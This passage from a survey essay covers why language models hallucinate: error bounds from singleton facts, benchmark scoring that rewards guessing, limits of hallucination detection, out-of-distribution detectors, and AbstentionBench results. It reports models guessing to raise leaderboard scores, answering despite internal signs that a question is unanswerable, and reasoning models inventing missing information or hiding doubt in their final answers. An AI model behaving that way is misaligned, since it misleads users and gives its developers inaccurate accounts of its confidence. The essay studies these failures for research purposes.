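The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that, given the corpus, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The second assumption can be relaxed to some extent, but *Innovation* (2026) points out that a weaker version of the bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough. With 364 false dates for every true one, the term with the factor of 300 can reach 82 percentage points, which leaves almost nothing of the bound for birthdays. The term is negligible for facts with vastly more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and when.

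The bound can't be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model that errs no more often than the share of facts seen once. A larger corpus doesn't necessarily help either, because in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once no matter how much one collects.

The argument does not explain errors on facts that recur often, such as capital cities, or that follow rules, such as sums. Nor does it explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Most publications are listed in several places, such as authors' web pages and library indexes, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suspect that limited model capacity is the cause.

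### From generating text to judging it

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues derives a more general bound by turning any language model into a judge of whether a statement is valid. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. Its test consists half of real text, which they assume is all true, and half of false statements drawn at random. If $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, the model's error rate when generating text satisfies

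$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the judge's cutoff. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the cutoff and how often real text contains them. The proof adds up the judge's two kinds of mistake:

1. Suppose the judge accepts a false statement. That statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, and the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much.
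2. Suppose the judge rejects true statements that make up a share $b$ of real text. They are $b/2$ of the test. Since the model is miscalibrated by only $\delta$, it must generate statements below the cutoff with a probability of at least $b-\delta$.
3. Few of those can be true. There are at most $|V|$ true statements, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the model generates false statements below the cutoff with a probability of at least $b-\delta-|V|/|E|$.
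4. Adding the false statements above and below the cutoff gives the bound.

If the newspaper's town has 20,000 people, a calibrated model spreads its 30% over millions of possible birthday statements, and each falls below the cutoff. The judge therefore accepts only the five birthdays in the corpus. It correctly rejects every false statement but also rejects 30% of the true ones, which make up 15% of the whole test. Doubling that 15% and subtracting 1/364 gives an error rate of at least 29.7%.

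The bound applies to any cause of misjudgement, so it also covers models that can't represent a pattern. Older language models predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" the same way, so when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong at least half the time.

Kalai and colleagues extend the singleton argument to questions, and they count "I don't know" as a valid reply. For $N$ training examples, with probability at least 99%,

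$$\text{err} \ \ge\ \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where sr, the singleton rate, is the share of training examples whose question gets a definite answer exactly once, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. This version works for birthdays. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 30% and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 28.0%. Putting more "I don't know" replies in the training text doesn't remove the errors on the rest, because a calibrated model gives that reply only about as often as the text does.

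### Why later training keeps the habit

These bounds apply to models that predict text well. After pretraining, however, developers train models to be helpful and truthful, which can make them less calibrated. On a multiple-choice test, the probabilities that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, assigned to its answers closely matched how often those answers were right before this later training, and matched less closely after it. This leaves the question of why hallucinations survive the later training.

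Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy, even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations may earn 5 or 6.

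In 2026 the same researchers published results that show this effect in two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table lists outcomes per 100 questions and scores calculated for several penalties, with a third row added for comparison.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
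| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it makes nearly four times as many errors as the other model. A penalty of more than about 0.08 points per error would reverse the ranking.

Guessing provably maximizes accuracy, but the claim that models guess for this reason is a hypothesis about how companies choose and train them. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions even though its developer faced the same leaderboards, so the incentive is evidently not decisive. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does find that models often answer despite internal signals that a question is unanswerable, which fits the hypothesis.

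### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$. Answering with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p-(1-p)L,$$

which is positive exactly when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the examiner sets $L/(1+L)=t$ and solves for the penalty:

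$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% requires 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 90% requires 9. These penalties express Chow's rule, with an abstention cost of $1-t$, in exam marks.

Tests have long penalized wrong answers, and some newer benchmarks do too. Stating the penalty in the question is less common, and it changes what a test can measure. If the penalty is hidden, a harsh one favors models that abstain often, while a mild one favors models that rarely abstain. If the question states the penalty, a single model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains.

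*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version of this work, published in *Nature* in April. It keeps the reduction and the singleton bound, calls questions with stated scoring "open rubric", and adds an experiment that applied a simple safeguard to four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't.

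The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared about accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score, including Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty is evidently not enough to make a model abstain at the right times, though developers can also use such scores as rewards in training.

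The 2026 paper concedes that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions penalties and still guess when it doesn't.

### Detecting false statements from true examples

If a model can't reliably withhold its errors, a separate program might catch them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked when this is possible in principle. Their detector has a list of candidate "languages", each a possible set of all the true statements. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would generate any given statement. After each example, it guesses whether the model ever generates a falsehood. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on, however late.

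Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists exactly when a learner could identify the true language from the same examples. E. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 had shown that identification is possible for very few collections of languages.

To see how a detector can fail, suppose a shop's valid voucher codes are either the whole numbers from 1 up to some last number or all the whole numbers from 1 onward. A chatbot hands out every one of these numbers, so it errs only if the valid codes end. An adversary shows the detector code 1 repeatedly. The detector must eventually report errors, since 1 might be the only valid code. When it does, the adversary switches to code 2 until the detector reports errors again, then to code 3, and so on. If the detector ever stops reporting errors, it fails in the case where the code it is being shown is the last valid one. Otherwise,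 the adversary works through every whole number, so all the codes are valid and the detector's reports were wrong infinitely often.

Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each language contains all multiples of some number, and they mistakenly state that no detector exists for it. The smallest number shown eventually identifies the language, so a detector does exist, but this error does not affect the theorem.

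The proof covers both directions. A learner that has identified the true language can check each of the model's statements against it. Conversely, a detector can help identify the language by testing each candidate language as if it were a model's output. The examples eventually rule out any candidate that lacks a true statement, and the detector eventually flags any that contains a false one.

Labelled errors make detection possible. Suppose the detector eventually receives every possible statement, each marked true or false. It can then check whether the model generates any statement marked false. If the model has an error, the detector eventually finds it, and otherwise it never raises an alarm. This works for every countable collection of languages, so the difficulty lies in having only correct examples. Similarly, Fang and colleagues found that a system often can't learn to detect unfamiliar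 inputs from ordinary inputs alone.

Neither result has much bearing on checking a single answer today. The detector evaluates the model as a whole, may need any number of examples, and has no way to determine when it has enough. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors it would need and whether it would still work if some labels were wrong.

In this setting, generating true statements is easier than detecting false ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, a generator can eventually produce only new true statements. The reduction above, in which a model that generates few errors must also be good at telling true statements from false ones, applies to models that match the full range of real text. The two results are compatible because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator can limit its output to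 a narrow, safe part of that range.

### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a more sweeping conclusion without any statistics. They adapt the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose a program lists all models of some kind and all possible questions, and every answer is a number:

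| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | **5** | 5 |
| Model 2 | 9 | 3 | **8** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 6 | 9 |

The bottom row gives the correct answers, which are the numbers on the diagonal plus 1. Model 0 is therefore wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1, and so on. A computer can work out the correct answers by running model $i$ on question $i$ and adding 1. The list can include every model that runs within a polynomial time limit, at every stage of its training, so more data or a better design doesn't prevent the error.

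With a small change to the construction, every model on the list makes infinitely many errors. If the correct answer to question $i$ differs from the answers of models 0 through $i$, then model 20 is wrong on question 20 and every later one. The argument also applies to any single computable model, because the list can contain just one.

But the correct answers in this proof are chosen only to contradict the models, and nothing in it suggests that people's actual questions have answers of this kind. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) also argues that infinitely many errors can be rare in practice. If people ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time and so on, a model that is wrong only on questions from number 20 onwards errs on about one query in a million.

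Xu and colleagues define a hallucination as any output that differs from the one correct answer, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues (2025) reply with a counterexample, a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, on the grounds that models can abstain.

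### The price in coverage

The diagonal argument can still apply to a system that is allowed to abstain. For any answer the system gives, one can imagine a world in which that answer is wrong, so a system with no information about the world can rule out errors only by never answering. Kalai and colleagues' counterexample works because someone has filled the database with correct answers.

The newspaper's ten sentences can play the same role. A model that gives the five birthdays in them and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, whatever the other birthdays are. If people ask about each birthday as often as the newspaper prints it, this model's coverage is about 70%. A model that always names a date gets nearly 30% of the questions wrong. The share of facts seen once therefore approximates both the error rate of a model that must answer and the coverage lost by one that may decline.

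For arbitrary facts, no method can avoid this choice without more information, because the corpus contains no clue to the missing dates. When facts follow a pattern, a system can safely answer more questions. El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy, for example, answers when all the rules that fit the examples agree. Access to the town's birth register would also raise coverage, though some questions have answers that nobody recorded.

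A database can easily follow the policy of answering only what the corpus contains, because it can look up whether it has an entry. A neural network has no list of entries to check. Its training leaves traces of millions of facts in the same set of numbers, and none of these theorems shows that the network can distinguish a birthday that was in its training data from one it is making up.

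## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs

The learnability theorems show that no detector can catch every kind of unfamiliar input, but one might still catch most of the kinds people think to try. Researchers have tested this mainly on image classifiers.

In the usual experiment, a researcher trains a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, then mixes new pictures from that dataset with pictures from another, such as photographs of house numbers. A detector scores every picture, and the researcher measures how well the scores separate the two sources. One measure is the AUROC. Another is FPR95, the share of pictures from the second dataset that the detector accepts when its cutoff is set to accept 95% of those from the first. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%.

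*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 methods, divides the outside datasets into near and far. For CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, the near datasets show other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far ones show digits, textures or landscapes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for such a division, so the researchers called a dataset "near" if detectors did badly on it, which makes ImageNet's near cases harder by definition.

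### Scores from a trained classifier

A classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers $z$, called features, and uses them to compute a score $s_k$ for each class $k$. The simplest detector flags a picture as unfamiliar if its highest softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$, is low. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this as a baseline in 2016.

The energy score skips the step that makes the probabilities add up to 100%:

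$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{s_k}.$$

Softmax gives the recycling plant's battery a 99.7% probability of being metal whether its scores are 8, 2 and 1 or −92, −98 and −99, but the energy score is 8.0 in the first case and −92.0 in the second. If real cans usually get about 12, even an energy score of 8 suggests that the item is unfamiliar. The maximum logit is a similar measure that uses only the largest $s_k$.

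Other detectors measure how far the features lie from those of the training pictures. The Mahalanobis method computes the average features $\mu_k$ of each class and how the features vary and covary, $\Sigma$, and then takes the distance to the nearest class:

$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = -\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k).$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an item is from the class average in standard deviations. Suppose one feature of cans has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated feature has a standard deviation of 5. An item 4 units from the average in the first feature has a squared distance of 16, while an item 10 units from the average in the second has a squared distance of only 4. The nearest-neighbour method uses the distance from $z$ to the $k$-th closest training picture and makes no assumption about the shape of the classes.

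A designer can also train the classifier on sample outliers. Outlier exposure adds a term to the training loss that rewards an even split between the classes on these samples:

$$\mathcal{L} = E_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,E_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers.

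### Open set recognition

These methods add a detector to a classifier built for a fixed list of classes. In 2013, Walter Scheirer and colleagues proposed building the open world into the classifier's objective. Their open space risk measures how much of the space beyond the known examples a classifier claims for its known classes. Zhang and colleagues adapt it to probabilities. If $f(x)$ is 1 when the system accepts an input and 0 when it rejects it, then

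$$R_O(f) = \frac{E_{\text{out}}[f(x)]}{E_{\text{out}}[f(x)] + E_{\text{in}}[f(x)]}.$$

A system that accepts 90% of ordinary inputs and 30% of outside ones has a risk of 0.3/(0.9 + 0.3), or 25%. Minimising this risk alone would favour a system that accepts very little, so the designer must balance it against mistakes on known classes. Computing the risk also requires choosing a distribution of outside inputs.

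*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) brought the idea to neural networks with a method called OpenMax. It measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for each likely class, estimates how extreme that distance is, and moves some of the probability to an "unknown" class. In the OpenOOD tests on ImageNet, OpenMax had a higher AUROC than the softmax baseline on far cases (89.3% against 85.2%) but a lower one on near cases (74.8% against 76.0%).

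### Why house numbers can seem more likely than the training pictures

Another approach is to model the ordinary inputs and flag any input that the model gives a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail completely. They trained Glow, a generative model that can compute the exact probability density it gives an image, on CIFAR-10. They measured likelihood as the average number of bits needed to encode each colour value, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

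The model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.46 bits per value to encode new CIFAR-10 pictures but only 2.39 for pictures of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the total difference was about 3,300 bits, which means the model gave a typical house number a density around $2^{3300}$ times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 picture. A detector that rejected unlikely images would therefore have rejected the CIFAR-10 pictures and accepted the house numbers. Two other types of generative model also gave house numbers the higher density. Training on house numbers did not produce the reverse error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) found the same problem in a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators.

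This can happen even if the model is perfect. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any one sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet 100 heads almost never happens, because it is only one sequence and there are vast numbers of mixed ones. If the coin got stuck on heads, a detector that looks for unlikely sequences would miss the change.

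The general formula, which Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, take from earlier work, compares the average log-likelihood of ordinary data $P$ and outside data $Q$ under a model $P_\theta$:

$$E_P[\log P_\theta] - E_Q[\log P_\theta] = D(Q\|P_\theta) - D(P\|P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. For the stuck coin and a perfect model, the terms add up to 0.511 − 0 + 0 − 0.673 = −0.162 per flip, which gives the factor of 11 million over 100 flips. House numbers are smoother and less varied than photographs of animals and vehicles, so the entropy terms favour them too.

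Kim and Yoon tested this account by adding noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. Only a little noise raised the AUROC from very low to nearly 100%. They then built a detector that adds more noise to images that are less similar to the training pictures, as measured by a separate pretrained network. The detector worked about as well when the generative model received only the noise, without the image. The useful information evidently came from the pretrained network's similarity measure, and the likelihood mostly reflected the amount of noise.

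The formula shows when a reversal is possible, but not why the model's divergence from the house numbers, $D(Q\|P_\theta)$, is small enough to permit it. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, cite earlier findings that models like Glow mainly capture local patterns and correlations between neighbouring pixels, which house numbers share. They also explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers. Probability is density times volume, and simple images can occupy such a thin region that even a very high density gives almost no probability. Their detector therefore accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the region around it is not thin.

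Other researchers correct for simplicity directly. According to *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024), likelihood closely follows how well ordinary compression software shrinks an image, so one can compare a model's likelihood with that of a second, more general model. *Resultant* (2024) argues that simplicity can't explain failures between datasets of similar complexity, and that the underlying cause is unresolved.

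A better model of the ordinary data does not always make a better detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and outside inputs follow an equally wide one centered on 2. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs, with its peak at 0, achieves an AUROC of about 86%. A terrible model with its peak far to the left achieves 92%, because it ranks smaller numbers as more ordinary. The best score for telling the two groups apart is the ratio of their densities, and the ordinary data can be used to estimate only one of them.

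### Which detector works best?

The table gives AUROCs from the 2023 OpenOOD tests as percentages, with near cases first and far cases second. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. ASH sets most activations in a late layer to zero before scoring.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
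| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 / 93.0 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 84.8 / 89.0 | not tested |

No method was best on every test. ASH was the best of these six on the full ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure did well on near cases partly because its sample outliers resembled one of the near test sets. It did worse than the softmax baseline on far cases for ImageNet-200.

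Zhang and colleagues also added altered pictures of known classes, such as blurred photographs and drawings, which a good detector should accept. Most detectors lost more than ten points on ImageNet's near cases. The softmax baseline fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, not far above chance. The detectors often couldn't distinguish a known animal in an unfamiliar style, such as a drawing of a dog, from an unfamiliar animal.

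Newer comparisons have not established a best method. In March 2026, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) still used OpenOOD to compare more than 20 methods. *RankOOD* (2025) compares 34 methods on small images, and its own method ranks second on near cases and third on far ones. On one dataset, it beats the strongest earlier method on near cases by half a percentage point of AUROC. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), a method called Residual did very well on far cases and poorly on near ones, while energy and two related methods tended to show the opposite pattern.

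Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, ran a test closer to actual use. They chose each detector's cutoff with one set of outside images and measured its accuracy on others, counting both correct labels for known objects and correct rejections of unknown ones. SCALE and NNGuide, included as the strongest performers on the OpenOOD leaderboard, did worse than the softmax baseline in 39 of 40 comparisons across five networks and four outside datasets.

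COSTARR came first in all 20 combinations of network and dataset. With its best network, it scored 78.8% on NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near datasets, compared with 74.4% for the softmax baseline. On plant photographs, a far dataset, it scored 87.9%, compared with 82.2%. COSTARR is the best candidate for a general winner, though the evidence comes from its inventors. On several further datasets, it was not significantly better than PostMax, the previous leader.

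Some of the pictures used as outliers in these tests are mislabeled. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an audit that found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the pictures in Places, a collection of scenes often used as outside data, and in 20% of those in Textures. A widely used set of near cases had an overlap of more than 40%. If 40% of the "outside" pictures are ordinary, even a perfect detector can rank those no better than chance, so its AUROC would be about 80%. Low scores on near cases may therefore be partly due to bad labels.

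### Text and vision-language models

Text classifiers can do even worse. Li and colleagues took BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on its own dataset. They then tested it on pairs from two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of pairs from the model's own dataset, the uncertainty-based scores accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs and more than 92% of the QNLI pairs, about as many as a random score would accept.

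Accepting the QNLI pairs is a more serious failure than accepting the SNLI pairs. SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, so BART may well get many of its pairs right, and accepting them could be reasonable. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and none of BART's three labels was made for that, so accepting those pairs is a failure to recognize a query outside BART's competence.

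CLIP, a vision-language model trained on pictures paired with text, can classify a picture by comparing it with written class names, without training on the particular task. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet and found that it detected far cases much better than a classifier trained on ImageNet, but its results on near cases were mixed. Most detectors didn't work with CLIP, so the researchers could try only the softmax baseline and the maximum logit. They also added a simple classification layer to DINOv2, a large model trained on images without labels, and it beat the ImageNet classifier in every case.

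For such models, an "unfamiliar" input is one outside the list of names they are given, even if similar inputs appeared in training. CLIP's training data probably included plenty of batteries, but a battery is still unfamiliar in this sense because it isn't on the recycling plant's list. The plant could add "battery" to the list, but someone would have to think of it.

### Unfamiliarity and error

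In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that detectors based on class scores respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. In one test, pictures from known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and pictures from new classes about six. The researchers also blurred the objects in another set of photographs to find which features depended on them. The features that normally respond to an object and raise its class score accounted for nearly all the variation in how novel a picture seemed.

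The hypothesis led to three predictions, and experiments supported all of them. The first was that hiding a known object would make it look novel, and blurring known objects reduced the AUROC from 67% to 54%. The second was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because it uses only the features relevant to each class. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit scored 88% and the Mahalanobis distance scored 60%. The third was that training on additional classes would help by creating more informative features, and 80 extra classes raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%.

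If a system detects unfamiliar inputs by the absence of expected features, a familiar object can hide a new one. A battery lying on top of a can might go undetected because the can activates all the expected features. New categories that resemble known ones are a problem for the same reason. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where a classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a similar one it knows.

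Li and colleagues go further and argue that the whole approach is misconceived. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, so it may never learn those that would identify an unfamiliar input. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 54%.

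To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, they trained a simple classifier directly on both ordinary and outside examples, which no real detector could do. Even this classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from a difficult set of outside images that resemble it, and its AUROC was still below 95% for the largest model they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. Using only the most relevant features improved the Mahalanobis method by more than ten points on average, but the features that helped detect one outside dataset made it harder to detect others.

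Adding an "other" class, a usual remedy, worked only for unfamiliar classes similar to the "other" examples used in training. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed to recognize hamsters and mice as unfamiliar. Outlier exposure, another usual remedy, reduced accuracy on altered pictures of known classes by more than ten points because it had trained the network to give low confidence to anything unusual.

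Part of this criticism matters less if the aim is to avoid wrong answers. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector flags an ImageNet photograph that shows several objects, because the photograph comes from the training source. But a classifier that must choose one label for such a photograph may well choose the wrong one, so abstaining could be sensible. Missing the dog that looks like a cat is a failure whether the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs or to avoid wrong answers, since the system gives a confident answer that can't be right.

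Researchers who build detectors have responded mainly to the familiarity hypothesis. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) accepts it and adds new features to the detector. To compute a class score, a network multiplies each feature by a weight. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar features get lost because many of these weights are close to zero, which suppresses features that matter only for other classes. Their method, COSTARR, compares both the original and the weighted features with the class average, then multiplies the similarity by the rescaled class score. On NINCO with an older network, the full method scored 0.699 on a combined measure of recognition and rejection, compared with 0.681 for original features alone and 0.365 for weighted features alone.

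The resulting score is meant to approximate the probability that an input belongs to a known class and that the predicted class is correct. The method therefore tends to reject known objects that the network has misclassified, which Rabinowitz and colleagues see as a possible advantage. But it can't recover features that the network never learned, so if a dog and a cat produce the same features, weighting those features won't separate them.

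Distance-based methods can also do much better than they did in Dietterich and Guyer's tests. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) describes an electronic nose that identifies plant diseases from the gases they give off. The researchers withheld one disease at a time and tested whether the system recognized it as new. The Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 97.1%, the highest of all the methods, and caught 87.3% of the new cases with a 5% false alarm rate. The softmax score from the same network did far worse. The researchers measured distance using only five features from the network, which may have included few of the irrelevant ones that Li and colleagues blame.

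### Outliers nobody chose

All of these results measure how well a detector separates ordinary inputs from outliers that a researcher chose. In lecture slides, Dietterich (2021) complains that these outliers rarely match real use, because a system that reads postcodes is unlikely to receive pictures of clothing. He considers new categories of the same general kind as the known ones more relevant. His example is a project to monitor stream health by classifying freshwater invertebrates into 54 groups, where a net may well bring up a species that belongs to none of them.

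The project could use ordinary specimens to set a cutoff that rejects only 5% of them, and this rate would hold for future ordinary specimens from the same source. But the project can't use them to estimate how many new species the detector would miss. Withholding ten of the 54 groups during training would give an estimate for those ten, but they might be easier or harder to detect than the new species that appear later.

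A detector's usefulness also depends on how often outliers occur, which a benchmark doesn't measure. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that detectors using common uncertainty scores accepted more than 60% of outside pictures on average when they accepted 95% of ordinary ones. Suppose 100 of the next 10,000 specimens belong to new species, and a slightly better detector misses 60 of them while still accepting 95% of the ordinary specimens. It catches 40 but also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary specimens, so about 93% of its alarms are false. An expert who checked a random sample of all incoming specimens could estimate both how often new species occur and how many the detector misses, but only for species that had already appeared among those specimens.

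## Tests of whether language models abstain

A language model usually runs without a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, so if it abstains, it does so in the text it generates. Researchers measure how often models abstain by asking them questions they should decline to answer. Some tests use questions that nobody could answer as asked, while others use hard factual questions that the model may be unable to answer correctly.

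### Questions nobody could answer as asked

AbstentionBench, the source of the prednisone question, contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions mixed with answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues chose 17 datasets from a shortlist of 82 existing ones and made three more by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. The 20 datasets cover six overlapping scenarios. The examples in the table are invented.

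| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | What will copper cost in 2060? |
| False premise | In which year did Portugal win its third World Cup in men's football? |
| Stale information | Who coaches Ajax now? |
| Subjective | Is jazz better than folk music? |
| Underspecified context | After a passage about a woman's move to Lyon that never mentions work: what was her job? |
| Underspecified intent | When is the national holiday? |

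Only the stale questions depend on a particular model's limits, so the benchmark mostly tests whether models detect flaws in questions rather than gaps in their own knowledge.

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall was nearly perfect on Known Unknowns, a dataset that includes questions about future events and unsolved problems. It was nearly zero on MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient.

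The table gives averages over all datasets for nine of the 20 models. DeepSeek R1 Distill is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 is a version of Qwen 2.5 32B, both with additional training in step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
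| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Model size made almost no difference to how often models abstained. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest but abstained only two percentage points more often. Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, had the best average but still gave a definite answer to 29% of the unanswerable questions.

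### The effect of reasoning training

The two reasoning models were more accurate than the models they came from, but they abstained much less. Recall fell by 20 points for the Llama model and 28 for the Qwen model, which gives the 24% average drop that Kirichenko and colleagues report. It also fell in mathematics and science, the main subjects of reasoning training. The models often made up the missing information and then solved the completed problem. Sometimes they expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answer.

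Longer reasoning didn't improve abstention. The researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at various lengths, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With more reasoning, the model became more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat on one dataset and got worse on others.

It is less clear that reasoning itself reduces abstention. OpenAI's o1 is also a reasoning model, but its recall of 66% is close to that of ordinary models. On one set of science questions, its abstention rose from 63% at low "reasoning effort" to 78% at medium, then fell to 60% at high. On two sets of mathematics problems, the setting made little difference.

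The Tülu 3 models give some further evidence, because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, lowered average recall by only one or two points, much less than the drop for the two reasoning models. Recall on questions with missing context fell earlier, when the model learned to imitate example conversations. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that these examples contained few such questions. If so, the important factor is whether the training material includes problems that the model should decline.

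The 20 models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier and are no longer current. The leading companies have since replaced theirs several times. Ren and colleagues reported in 2026 that the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B never recognized its own failures in mathematics. This suggests that the problem persisted beyond the models in AbstentionBench, though Ren and colleagues' test measured a different ability.

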